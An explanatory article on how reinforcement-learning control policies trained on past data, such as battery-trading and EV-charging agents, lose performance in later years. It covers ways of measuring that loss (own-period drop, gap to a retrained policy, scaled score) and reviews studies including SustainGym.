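# Reinforcement-learning policies trained on past data and tested on later years: how performance loss is measured and reduced

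## Why policies trained on past data can fail in later years

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It suits tasks that involve many linked decisions, such as when to charge a battery, how much stock to order or which server should run the next computing job. Trial and error on real equipment is slow and can be costly, so engineers often train the agent on historical data, such as a few years of electricity prices or customer demand. They then stop the training and use the agent in later years. Prices, weather and demand in those years differ from the historical data, so the agent may earn much less reward than it did in training.

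The usual mathematical description of the task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment produces a reward r and a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes; in current work it is usually a neural network. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, which might be a day or a year of operation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return

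J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy that maximises J is the best one for a fixed set of probabilities. If the probabilities change, it may no longer be.

### Recorded data as a training environment

An agent's actions change only part of its environment. Charging a battery raises the battery's charge level, but a small battery has no noticeable effect on the market price of electricity. Prices, weather and similar series are exogenous data: they affect the agent, and its actions do not change them. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give this split a formal shape. They write the part of the state that responds to actions as x and the exogenous input as ξ, and combine the two in one update:

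xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) assume that the agent knows the function f, which describes physics or bookkeeping, and doesn't know only the probability distribution behind ξ. One of their examples is a reservoir, where tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the natural inflow minus the release. The operator chooses the release, while the inflow depends on the weather.

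This structure makes it possible to train policies in a simulator built from archived data. For a battery, the simulator gives the policy the first recorded price and the current charge level, receives an action, calculates the new charge level and the money earned, and moves on to the next recorded price. Since prices would have been the same whatever the battery did, one archive can score any policy, including policies that behave nothing like the operator of the time. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) used this property to train ordering policies at Amazon, treating each historical record as one path from a simulator.

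Replaying past data has weaknesses even when conditions do not change from year to year. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, points out that simulations on past market data commonly assume the agent's trades are too small to move prices, and that historical data do not show what prices would have followed a different large trade. Maran and colleagues mention that, under mild assumptions, a modeller can partly address this by subtracting the cost of price impact from the reward and leaving the price series unchanged. Past decisions can also distort the data. A shop cannot sell more than it stocks, so sales during past shortages can understate demand. Madeka and colleagues estimated the unmet demand from the number of customers who viewed a product's web page while it was out of stock.

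Replaying recorded series is a guide to the future only if future series come from the same distribution, as Sinclair and colleagues assume in their analysis. This assumption fails when the data of later years differ from those of the training years, which is called temporal distribution shift. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) contains a proof that an agent can drop an exogenous reward term without losing the best policy, provided that the term is simply added to the rest of the reward. But a battery's reward is price multiplied by energy, so a policy needs the price to trade well and cannot avoid the shift by ignoring exogenous data.

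### A battery that stops trading

A made-up battery that stores 1 MWh illustrates what can then go wrong. Its efficiency is 0.8 when charging and 0.9 when discharging, the values that Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet (2026) assume for a pumped-storage dam in *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At a price of p per MWh, filling the battery therefore costs p/0.8, and emptying it earns 0.9p.

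In the training years the price is about €30 at night and €70 in the late afternoon. The agent learns a policy of buying below €40 and selling above €60, and each daily cycle earns €63 − €37.50 = €25.50. In a later year the price is €100 at night and €180 in the afternoon, and never falls below €100. The battery starts that year full. The policy sells at the first price of €100 and earns €90, but the battery then stands idle for the rest of the year because the policy buys only below €40. Buying at €100 and selling at €180 would have earned €162 − €125 = €37 a day, which is more than in the training years and adds up to over €13,000 over the year. The policy misses this profit because it learned fixed price levels, while profit depends on how the current price compares with the prices that follow it.

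Such a loss can have several causes, the simplest of which is unfamiliar input. No price of €100 occurred in training, so nothing in the data determined what the network would do at that price. It happened to continue the rule "above €60, sell", but another network with the same training score might have done something else. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a benchmark of computing-resource control, reports a similar failure after a change of workload rather than year. An agent trained on randomly drifting traffic violated no service targets on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic. On two kinds of traffic with sudden surges, which were absent from its training, violations rose to 13.7 and 19.1. A simple rule based on processor use did better, which the paper attributes to the rule not being trained on any traffic, although the rule did have to be calibrated.

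A policy can also fail on familiar inputs if the market's dynamics have changed. Suppose the training years had contained a few spikes to €100. The policy would have learned to sell at that price, because in the old market a spike soon fell back to €70 or €30. In the later year, €100 is the low point of the day and €180 follows, so the best action at the same price and charge level is to buy. Training on more of the old data would only have reinforced this error. Including the past few days' prices in the policy's input might help it distinguish the two markets.

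A policy can also perform worse in later years because familiar situations occur in different proportions, even if the best action in each stays the same. Suppose the training years contain ten windless days a year with high prices from morning to night, and the later year contains a hundred. Training rewards average performance, so a network of limited size may handle the ten days badly while barely lowering J. In the later year, the same mistakes reduce the return ten times as much. This is one reason why the training mixture, the shares in which past periods enter training, matters. A policy that acted perfectly in every situation would make no such mistakes, although its return would still change with the mix of days. A similar change occurred in electric-car charging. In *SustainGym*, a suite of test environments for energy control, Yeh, Li and colleagues (2023) show that arrival and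 departure times at a charging network at Caltech changed markedly between autumn 2019 and spring 2020, when the pandemic began.

A policy can overfit to one historical path even if the market doesn't change. A recorded year is only one of the many paths that the same market could have produced, and an agent that replays it hundreds of times can learn patterns that arose by chance. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to move money between shares and bonds on a price history that restarts whenever it runs out. To reduce the repetition, they added synthetic histories made by resampling blocks of the real one. Their full method earned less in training and more on data outside it, as one would expect if the synthetic histories prevent memorising. The synthetic histories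 helped less alone than when combined with trading costs that rose gradually during training, and an agent trained with both but rewarded for plain profit still overfitted.

In real data the causes arrive together. Klicks and colleagues trained on Belgian electricity prices from 2007–2009, used 2010–2011 to select the best version of each policy, and tested on 2012–2025. A policy that saw absolute prices and the calendar captured 78.9% of the best possible profit in the selection years and 28.8% in the test years. Memorising the training path cannot explain much of this fall, since the policy had scored 75.3% on the training years themselves, although selection does flatter the 78.9%. What had changed was the market:

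| Belgian prices, € per MWh | 2007–2009 | 2010–2011 | 2012–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.60 | 47.84 | 70.44 |
| Standard deviation | 40.09 | 27.69 | 72.46 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 | −500.00 |
| 95th percentile | 104.68 | 70.50 | 206.02 |

The training years had no negative prices, so these were unfamiliar input for the policy. But hiding the price level from the policy made results worse. A policy that saw only how current prices and calendar patterns compared with recent history reached 10.3% in the test years. Klicks and colleagues suggest that such inputs leave out too much information about the size of a trading opportunity.

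Changing one input at a time shows more clearly what caused a loss. In *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series in Battery Energy Management*, Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues (2026) ran such single-factor tests and also tested policies across industrial sites. Their controllers learned by imitating an optimiser, not by reinforcement learning, so the results apply only loosely to reinforcement learning. Success on unseen data varied with the profile, and policies from sites with high activity transferred most reliably.

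### Five components that can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep stricter accounts. They start from one step of interaction, in which the environment is in state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes action a, and a next state s′ and a reward r follow. The joint probability of these splits into five factors:

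p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The factor p(s) counts separately only at the start of an episode, because every later state comes out of the step before. In this scheme a distribution shift exists only if at least one of the five underlying mechanisms differs between the two conditions. Applied to the battery, they are:

| Component | Meaning for the battery | Effect of a change of year |
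|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Charge level and price when an episode begins | Frequent, since episodes begin on days from the new year |
| Observation mechanism | How meters and data feeds produce the policy's input | Only if someone replaces a sensor or rescales the inputs |
| Policy implementation | How the controller turns network output into an action | Only if hardware or numerical precision changes |
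| Transition dynamics | The next price and the next charge level | The usual point of entry |
| Reward mechanism | Payment for a given price and energy flow | Only if a new tariff, tax or fee changes the formula |

Calendar drift usually enters through the transition dynamics, because the price is part of the state and its next value follows a new pattern. Yeh and colleagues write that in their environments the transition dynamics shift while the state space, action space and reward function stay the same. The classification depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Wibowo and colleagues, for example, classify the weather and lighting changes in a driving benchmark as initial-state shifts. By the same logic, if a simulator picked a whole day's price curve at midnight and stored it in the state, price drift would be an initial-state shift. If the modeller left the price out of the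 state, the same drift would be a change in the reward mechanism.

These components do not correspond one to one with the causes of loss. A single change in how prices evolve can bring unfamiliar inputs, new frequencies and new best actions at once. Overfitting to one path does not count as distribution shift in this scheme, because no mechanism has changed. The scheme is most useful for checking claims of robustness. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, random noise in the observations cut the return of a simulated running robot from 5,751 to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it to 3,790. Equal noise settings need not be equally severe. Still, a policy that copes with disturbed actions may fail with disturbed sensors, and neither test involves a new price regime.

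### Related problems with other origins

Temporal shift is different from the gap between a simulator and reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and real environments, and the performance gap as the difference in one policy's return between the two. Simplified models of friction, contact or sensors cause the reality gap, which is present from the first day of operation and narrows with a better simulator. Temporal shift can remain a problem even with a perfect simulator. For example, a policy trained in a perfect battery simulator on 2019 prices could still perform worse on 2021 prices. It is also useful to separate the change in the environment from the loss in return when studying temporal shift, because a large change in prices may reduce one policy's return slightly and another's greatly.

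In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a log of someone else's decisions and their results, and its new policy may favour actions that the log hardly contains. The agent can then only guess the value of those actions, even if the world has not changed, so Wibowo and colleagues do not count this gap in coverage as a source of distribution shift. Sinclair and colleagues explain that the gap largely disappears when the only unknowns are exogenous, because replaying the data gives the outcome of any action. Part of the gap remains in Amazon's sales records, where some demand is hidden.

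Finally, some agents keep learning while the world changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise the habit of training a policy, freezing it and retraining it once performance has dropped, which they call "train-then-fix". They borrow a definition of continual reinforcement learning as any problem in which the best agents never stop learning, and they say that changes after deployment, such as market shifts and seasonal variation, create such problems. Their examples include the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers to riders has updated itself from live results since 2021 and brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. They concede that a fixed policy is enough where the agent can master the whole environment, as in checkers, and they quote the Lyft team's admission that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".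 An agent that keeps learning needs a test of how fast it recovers after a change, whereas Yeh and colleagues test how well an agent copes with conditions that were absent from its training.

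## How the loss in later years is measured

A policy's return in a later year depends on the year as well as the policy. For example, a battery earns more when prices swing widely, whichever policy controls it. Every measure of loss therefore compares the return with another figure, such as the same policy's return in its training period or a different policy's return in the same later year. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

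### Four measures that can disagree

Let J(π, old) be the return of policy π on held-out data from its training period, and J(π, new) its return in the later period. The own-period drop is the fall between them as a share of the in-distribution result:

D = [J(π, old) − J(π, new)] / J(π, old)

A negative D means that the policy earned more in the later period. The gap to a retrained policy stays within the later period. If π′ has the same design as π but learned from the later period's data, the gap is

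G = [J(π′, new) − J(π, new)] / J(π′, new)

The scaled score places the return between that of a simple baseline b, such as a fixed rule, and the hindsight optimum J*, the most that a controller with advance knowledge of the whole period could have earned:

S = [J(π, new) − J(b, new)] / [J*(new) − J(b, new)]

A policy no better than the baseline scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100%. If the baseline is an idle battery that earns nothing, S is the share of the best possible profit. The worst-year return is the lowest return over all test years y:

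W = min J(π, y)

The first three measures give very different pictures of two invented policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return in its own period | 100 | 100 |
| Return in the later period | 80 | 150 |
| Retrained policy, later period | 82 | 300 |
| Simple rule, later period | 60 | 140 |
| Hindsight optimum, later period | 100 | 340 |
| Own-period drop | 20% | −50% |
| Gap to the retrained policy | 2.4% | 50% |
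| Scaled score | 50% | 5% |

Policy A seems to have aged badly, but retraining would recover only 2 of the 20 units it lost. The later period simply offered less. Policy B earns 50% more than in its own period and still loses half of what was attainable. It also barely beats the simple rule. A short identity connects the two percentages:

1 − D = (1 − G) × J(π′, new) / J(π, old)

The last factor measures how much higher or lower returns were in the later period for a policy trained on that period. The identity is 0.80 = 0.976 × 0.82 for Policy A and 1.5 = 0.5 × 3 for Policy B. An operator deciding whether to retrain needs G, while one who budgeted from the old returns needs D.

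The worst-year return matters to an operator whom one bad year could ruin. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that classify photographs, medical records and texts, reports performance in the worst later period alongside the average over all later periods. In control tasks, the lowest return may come from a year when little could be earned rather than from poor decisions. For example, a policy may earn its lowest return, 30, in a calm year when the hindsight optimum is 32, even if it came closer to the optimum that year than in any other. Taking the minimum of S instead of J avoids this problem, although S becomes erratic in years when the optimum barely beats the baseline. Adding years can lower either minimum but never raise it, so two policies have to be compared over the same years.

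### Choosing the reference

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) arrange results in a matrix that shows both the own-period drop and the gap. They divided dated collections of school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts into periods, trained a model on all data up to each period, and tested every model on every period. Each row belongs to one training cutoff and each column to one test period. Comparing results along a row gives the own-period drop, while comparing them down a column gives the gap between models with older and newer training data on the same test. The same layout works for control policies, with price years as the rows and columns.

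The retrained models in this matrix learn from the new period and everything before it. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time-series models, also recommends a reference trained on old and new data together. It warns that a reference trained and tested on only the new data, or only the old data, can inflate the gap to a size "unattainable in reality". This is plausible for control policies, because a policy trained only on 2021 can specialise in 2021, while a policy meant for many kinds of year has to give up some of that advantage. However, a reference trained on both periods can also make the gap look too small. If the agent learns to sell at €100 from the old data and to buy at that price from the new data, training on both may produce a weaker policy than training on the new data alone.

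Both references learn from data that nobody has when the later period begins. *SustainGym* uses a reference of this kind, trained on the later year. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which concerns predictive models for loans, describes a more practical alternative. It compares a model trained once, on loans issued before 2010, with one retrained for each later window on the three preceding years. A lender could have achieved any advantage the retrained model shows, because that model uses only data from before each window.

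A retrained reference can also show that distribution shift is not the cause of poor results. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, includes an analysis of police stops in New York. Models had to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and between places, but training models on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The paper suggests that the data for some groups and places were noisier. Similarly, a battery policy may do badly in a later year because prices that year were harder to predict, for old and new policies alike.

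The hindsight optimum must be chosen as carefully as the retrained policy, because a policy's score depends on which optimum it is compared with. Yin and colleagues calculate a battery controller's saving as the electricity cost without a battery minus the cost with one. They divide this by the saving of an optimiser that knew the entire year's demand, sunshine and prices. At one of their five industrial sites, a learned controller achieved 69.7% of this optimiser's saving. The same controller achieved 102.9% of the saving of a second optimiser, which also knew the future but planned only one day at a time.

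Their full-year optimiser accounted for battery wear as well as electricity cost, but the score counts only electricity cost. At another site, the optimiser saved €1,512 but would have saved €2,058 if it had ignored wear. A learned controller saved €933 there, which is 62% of the first figure and 45% of the second. Two studies that both report a "share of the optimum" may therefore define the optimum differently.

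### Small, negative and uniformly low returns

Wibowo and colleagues use a degradation percentage with the same form as the own-period drop:

degradation = (training reference − evaluation score) / training reference × 100%

The formula divides the drop in return by the return under the original conditions, which must be positive. It has been applied to published results from several simulators, including a driving simulator in which the test conditions changed the weather, lighting or roads, not the year. The percentage can exceed 100 if the return under the test conditions is negative. On unfamiliar road layouts, the return of a method called CURL fell from about 87 to −2.5, a degradation of 102.87%.

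A fixed cost can produce such figures without any change in behaviour. Suppose a battery earns 10 in its own period and 8 later, a drop of 20%. Deducting a grid fee of 9 from each period changes the returns to 1 and −1, and the drop to 200%. A negative reference also reverses the sign, so a fall from −1 to −2 gives D = −100%, which looks like an improvement. The scaled score avoids both problems because the fee cancels out of its numerator and denominator. If no baseline or optimum is available, the difference in money is safer than a percentage.

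Measuring loss as a percentage can also make a policy that was already poor look good. In the driving simulator's hardest weather and lighting, DrQ had the smallest loss of the seven methods, at 40%, while SRM lost 51%. But DrQ's return fell from 38 to 23 and SRM's from 92 to 45, so SRM's return was still about twice as high.

An unchanged result can also mean complete failure. In a simulated hand-manipulation benchmark, VRL3 had a success rate of about 90% in training, but 0% after both an easy and a hard change of colours. Wibowo and colleagues describe the matching 0% results as persistent poor performance, not robustness. Reporting the raw returns beside the percentages makes such cases visible.

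### Training days, model selection and random seeds

The reference should come from days the policy did not train on. Otherwise, the own-period drop combines the effects of the later year and of memorising the training data. If a policy earns 100 on its training days, 90 on unseen days from the same years and 80 later, its drop is 20% from the first figure and 11% from the second. The driving references above are averages over the last tenth of training, taken from published learning curves, so Wibowo and colleagues call the resulting percentages approximate.

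Holzinger and Colletti hold out 30% of every period from training for this purpose, and Yao and colleagues hold out 10%, or 20% for their hospital data. Holding out single random days works less well for prices and weather, because neighbouring days resemble each other. Holding out whole weeks spread over the seasons works better.

Model selection can leak information from the test year into the result. Training produces many versions of a policy, and a researcher who picks the one with the highest test-year score is selecting partly for luck. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be about 9 points above the true level on average. Choosing network sizes or input variables after looking at test-year results has a similar effect.

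Studies differ in how they choose which version of a model to test. Holzinger and Colletti train for a fixed number of passes and always use the final version. Yin and colleagues trained on one year, selected a model on the following month and tested it on the year after that. *WILDS* selects models on separate data collected under changed conditions, and found that this worked as well as or better than selecting on data similar to the training data, though it notes that an earlier study on another benchmark found the reverse. For policies meant for later years, selecting on a period between the training and test years keeps the data in chronological order.

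Many random seeds are no substitute for many years. A seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights, so repeating the training with ten seeds shows how much the result depends on those choices. It does not show how the policy would do in another year. For a score averaged over Y test years and K seeds, if the two sources of variation are independent,

variance of the average ≈ σ²(year) / Y + σ²(seed) / K

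Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points between years and 5 points between seeds. With ten seeds and one year, the standard error of the mean score is 15.1 points. With a hundred seeds it is still 15.0, but with ten seeds and five years it falls to 6.9. The five-year figure assumes that years are independent, which may not hold because an energy crisis can last for several years. Treating time steps as independent samples is even more misleading. The test year used by Yin and colleagues contains 35,040 quarter-hours, but one cold winter can affect thousands of them together.

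The choice of datasets can bias a benchmark. Yao and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 20% between familiar and later periods, but they had included only datasets with substantial falls. The 20% therefore does not estimate how much a typical model loses over time. *WILDS* also left out candidate datasets, including tests on later Amazon and Yelp reviews, because many of the candidates showed only modest drops.

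### Following performance over successive episodes

An average over a whole test period doesn't show whether performance is rising or falling. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* with three imaginary agents that all have an average return of 10 while conditions steadily worsen. One agent's return stays constant, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest but ends lowest. They recommend treating the returns of successive episodes as a time series and offer two methods, one for when the experimenter controls the shift and one for when the experimenter does not.

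An experimenter who does can run the trained agent twice, once with a shift halfway through and once without. The effect is a difference in differences:

effect = (shifted run after − shifted run before) − (control run after − control run before)

In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, both runs are identical until the shift, so the "before" terms cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues plot the raw returns, the difference at each episode, and the running total of the differences. They rank agents by the final total.

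Without control over the shift, they extend each agent's returns 100 episodes into the future with a damped trend. The forecast h episodes ahead is

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

where φ, between 0 and 1, makes the trend fade. They put a 99% prediction interval around it and count one agent as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap. The default number of seeds is ten.

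These experiments did not involve later years. In Atari games, the researchers attacked agents by altering the images they saw. Agents trained with the algorithm A2C generally withstood constant attacks better than agents trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. When the attacks came at random moments, PPO's forecasts were higher, but the intervals overlapped except in Pong. The researchers also replaced some of the five cooperating agents in a simulated power system. Replacing one or two with agents trained in another group did little harm, and replacing three did a lot. Replacing just one with an untrained agent did more harm than replacing three with trained ones.

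For policies tested in later years, plots of differences are more useful than forecasts. A damped-trend forecast extends the past trend in returns and cannot predict a price crisis. Raw daily returns also vary with the seasons, which can look like decay or recovery. Plotting the daily difference from a retrained policy on the same days removes much of this seasonal pattern and shows when the two policies' returns began to differ.

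Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score (SAS) for agents that go on learning after a shift. They first put performance on a scale from 0 to 1, using fixed lower and upper bounds for the task. A return of −100 becomes 0.90 if the bounds are −1000 and 0, but would become 0.50 if the lower bound were −200, so the choice of bounds matters. Z_pre and Z_post are the average levels in a window before and a window after the shift. Z_min is the lowest level after the shift, and Z_end is the level when the window closes. An intermediate value moves the later average part of the way towards the earlier one:

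Z_final = Z_post − [(1 − Z_post) / (2 − Z_post)] × (Z_post − Z_pre)

The score is then

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + T × (1 − (Z_end − Z_min)) × (1 − Z_end)]

where T is the recovery time as a share of the window. It is 0 if the agent needed no recovery and 1 if it needed one but never reached the target level.

The SAS is unsuitable as a measure of loss because it mixes general competence with recovery. For example, one agent averages 0.9 before the shift and 0.6 after it. After the shift it falls to 0.3 and ends at 0.8, never reaching its target of 0.9. Its Z_final is 0.686 and its SAS is 0.67. A second agent with the same results after the shift, but an average of only 0.6 before it, has an SAS of 0.63, so the agent that lost more scores higher. This happens because Wibowo and colleagues adjusted the SAS to give credit for performance before the shift.

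The score was tested on agents that had to reach a target on a 30 × 30 grid. Each condition had five runs of 400 episodes, with a shift after episode 250. When the obstacles began to move, agents trained with DQN scored 0.837 and those trained with PPO, also a standard algorithm, scored 0.386. When the agents' field of view shifted by one cell, PPO agents scored higher, at 0.733 compared with 0.530 for DQN. Scores varied widely between runs in several conditions.

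The relevant measure for a policy that stays fixed in later years is the immediate impact, which Wibowo and colleagues report separately as the change from the last episode before the shift to the first one after it. In their grid experiment, this figure is of little use because the success rate they plot is a moving average over 50 episodes, which one new episode can change by at most 0.02. The reported impacts lie between −0.020 and 0.004, even though DQN's average success fell by 0.518 after the change in its field of view. Measuring a fixed policy's loss requires comparing averages over many episodes before and after the shift. Recovery time would also be misleading, because a fixed policy doesn't learn and any recovery would come from the market.

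### Replacing one input series at a time

A simulator built from recorded data can replay the same days with only one series replaced, for example with new prices but the old weather and demand. Any change in the score then comes from that series.

Yin and colleagues ran this test on their imitation-trained controllers. They took those from two industrial sites, which they number 10 and 12, and kept them fixed. They then replaced one input at a time with the demand pattern of another site, solar output measured in Helsinki in 2020, or German day-ahead prices from 2021. Each new series kept its place in the calendar and was rescaled to the peak or price range of the original. They ran each at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 times that size, which gave nine conditions, and recalculated the hindsight optimum for each one. Ten seeds per controller gave these shares of the optimum:

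| Input replaced | Site 12 controllers | Site 10 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76–77% | 62–63% |
| Prices | 74–75% | 54–59% |
| Demand | 65–74% | 16–43% |
| Solar output | 62–68% | down to −8% |

A negative share means that the site paid more with the battery than without it. The solar replacement reduced performance the most, and the site 10 controllers lost far more than those from site 12. The site 10 results also varied more between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 20.3 points, compared with at most 7.6 for site 12. Yin and colleagues think that site 12 offered more varied examples of profitable charging and discharging, while the battery at site 10 was often idle. This explanation is tentative because the test included only two training sites.

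The results do not show how much of the loss came from the policy's mistakes and how much from the difficulty of the new data. Recalculating the optimum corrects for how much money was available, but not for how hard it was to earn without knowing the future. Retraining controllers under each of the nine conditions would have shown how much of the loss was avoidable.

Single replacements also miss effects that arise only when several inputs change together. For prices and solar output,

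total change = effect of prices + effect of solar output + interaction

If a policy loses 5 points with new prices alone, 10 with new solar output alone and 30 with both, the interaction accounts for the remaining 15. Such interactions are likely in energy data, because sunny days tend to lower electricity prices. Combining Helsinki sunshine with German prices from other years breaks this daily connection, so the data may contain combinations that no real year would.

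The small effect of the 2021 prices is easy to misread because Yin and colleagues had compressed those prices into the old tariff range. This removed most of the change in price level and left mainly the new timing. One of their two controller types did not receive prices as an input, so new prices could change the value of its actions but not the actions themselves. The test therefore shows that the controllers tolerated a new pattern of prices within roughly the old range. Testing whether they would have coped with the actual 2021 prices would require running them on the original series.

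## Energy controllers trained on 2019 data and tested on 2021

In each experiment with SustainGym, their suite of energy-control tasks, Yeh and colleagues used the same algorithms to train some agents in an original setting and others in a shifted setting, then tested both groups in the shifted setting. This measures the performance gap between the original policies and retrained ones. It doesn't measure how much the original policies' performance dropped after the shift, because the researchers published no results from the original setting.

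SustainGym has five tasks, and four of them have a shift experiment:

| Task | What changes | Original setting | Shifted setting (used for testing) | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle charging | Charging sessions and grid emissions | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Slightly better |
| Data centre | Grid emissions | May 2019 | May 2021 | Almost none |
| Power plant | Wind power on the grid | None | 300 MW | Worse |
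| Building | Outdoor temperature | Summer 2004 | Winter 2003 | Much better |

Only the charging and data centre experiments test agents on a later year. The power plant experiment adds wind power to the same recorded days, and the building experiment tests agents on an earlier period in a different season. The last column is in words because Yeh and colleagues plot the returns and list no scores. In the fifth task, an agent controls a battery's bids in an electricity market. SustainGym includes summer and winter data for this task, but the published experiments do not compare agents across the two seasons.

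### The charging task

The charging task simulates two real networks, one with 54 stations at Caltech and one with 52 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It uses charging sessions recorded between autumn 2018 and summer 2021. Each episode covers one day in five-minute steps.

At each step the agent observes the time of day, how much longer each car is expected to stay and how much energy it still needs. It also observes the latest marginal emissions rate (the extra carbon dioxide caused by one more kilowatt-hour of demand) and forecasts of that rate for the next three hours. For the Caltech network, these observations total 146 numbers. Drivers provide the departure times and energy needs, and they can be wrong. If a car overstays, its remaining time becomes negative.

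The agent then sets a current for every station. In one version of the task it chooses any value up to 32 amps, and in another it chooses 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32. The cables and transformers cannot supply every station at full power, so the simulator can replace an impossible combination with the nearest possible one. The reward for a step is

reward = E × (v − c × m) − overload penalty

where E is the energy delivered, v a fixed profit per kilowatt-hour, c the price of a kilogram of carbon dioxide and m the marginal emissions rate. In the shift experiments the simulator corrected all impossible actions, which removed the overload penalty. As long as v is greater than c × m, an agent does best by delivering all the requested energy before the cars leave, and by using the cleanest hours when there is time to wait. The profit v is the same in every year, so the experiment does not test a change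 in electricity prices.

Drivers behaved very differently in 2021. To measure this, Yeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 30 bell-shaped distributions, to the sessions of each of four periods. They then calculated how well each model predicted the sessions of every period. These are the average log-likelihoods for the sessions of summer 2021, where a higher number means a better prediction:

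| Period the model was fitted to | Caltech | JPL |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| Autumn 2019 | 0.00 | 1.88 |
| Spring 2020 | −4.05 | 2.00 |
| Summer 2021 | 5.52 | 5.24 |

If these scores are natural logarithms, the 2021 model gave a typical Caltech session from summer 2021 about 170 times the probability density that the summer 2019 model gave it, and a typical JPL session about 34 times. Both factors are somewhat too high because the 2021 model was trained on the same sessions it was scored on. The summer 2019 model had the same advantage on its own Caltech sessions, where it scored 4.23, compared with 0.40 on the 2021 Caltech sessions.

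Yeh and colleagues describe the start of the pandemic, between autumn 2019 and spring 2020, as the most drastic change, but their scores suggest that a larger one came later. At Caltech, the model trained on autumn 2019 data scored 3.55 on spring 2020 sessions, while the model trained on spring 2020 data scored −4.05 on summer 2021 sessions. The spring 2020 data may include some weeks before the lockdowns, which could explain why the first change looks smaller.

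Emissions also changed as power plants joined and left the Californian grid. Yeh and colleagues plot the marginal emissions rate by time of day for May 2019 and May 2021 in two regions of the state, and show that forecasts of it are less accurate at longer horizons. The charging experiment changes sessions and emissions together, so its results cannot show which change mattered more.

### Why the small gap in charging is hard to interpret

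Yeh and colleagues trained six kinds of charging agent. Three used a single agent to control the whole network: PPO with continuous currents, PPO with the five fixed levels, and SAC, another standard algorithm. The other three were multi-agent versions of the same methods, in which each station had its own agent and all the agents used the same policy and split the reward evenly. They trained the agents on synthetic days drawn from the mixture models for summer 2019 or summer 2021, and tested them on the whole of summer 2021.

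Agents trained on 2021 data generally did slightly better than agents trained on 2019 data, but this small gap is hard to interpret because most of the agents did no better than random actions. Agents that learned nothing useful from either year's data will earn similar returns however much drivers changed their habits. Only multi-agent PPO with fixed levels clearly beat random actions, so evidence about the effect of the pandemic can come only from that one algorithm on one task.

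Random actions are probably a fairly strong baseline. A random choice among the five levels averages 16 amps, or about 3.3 kilowatts at 208 volts, a common supply voltage for American chargers. At that rate a car receives 16 kilowatt-hours in about five hours. On one Caltech day plotted by Yeh and colleagues, most drivers asked for between 8 and 20 kilowatt-hours, so a car parked for a working day would often leave with all it needed. However, random charging fails drivers who leave early, and it ignores emissions. Yeh and colleagues compared the learned agents with other controllers and with the best results possible in hindsight, and concluded that the agents had much room to improve.

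Even a competent agent might have lost little performance. Its observations include which cars are present, how long they are expected to stay and how much energy they need, so a shift in arrival times may change how often each situation occurs without changing the best action in it. Arrival patterns matter mainly when the agent could delay charging a car until electricity is cleaner, because cars that arrive in the meantime may use up the network's capacity.

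For each algorithm and training period, Yeh and colleagues tried three learning rates with three random seeds each and kept the run with the best training performance, so a slight difference between two selected runs could be due to chance. The agents trained for 2021 were also unusually well matched to the test, because their synthetic training days came from a model fitted to the same summer they were tested on. Agents trained on a different part of 2021 might have shown an even smaller benefit.

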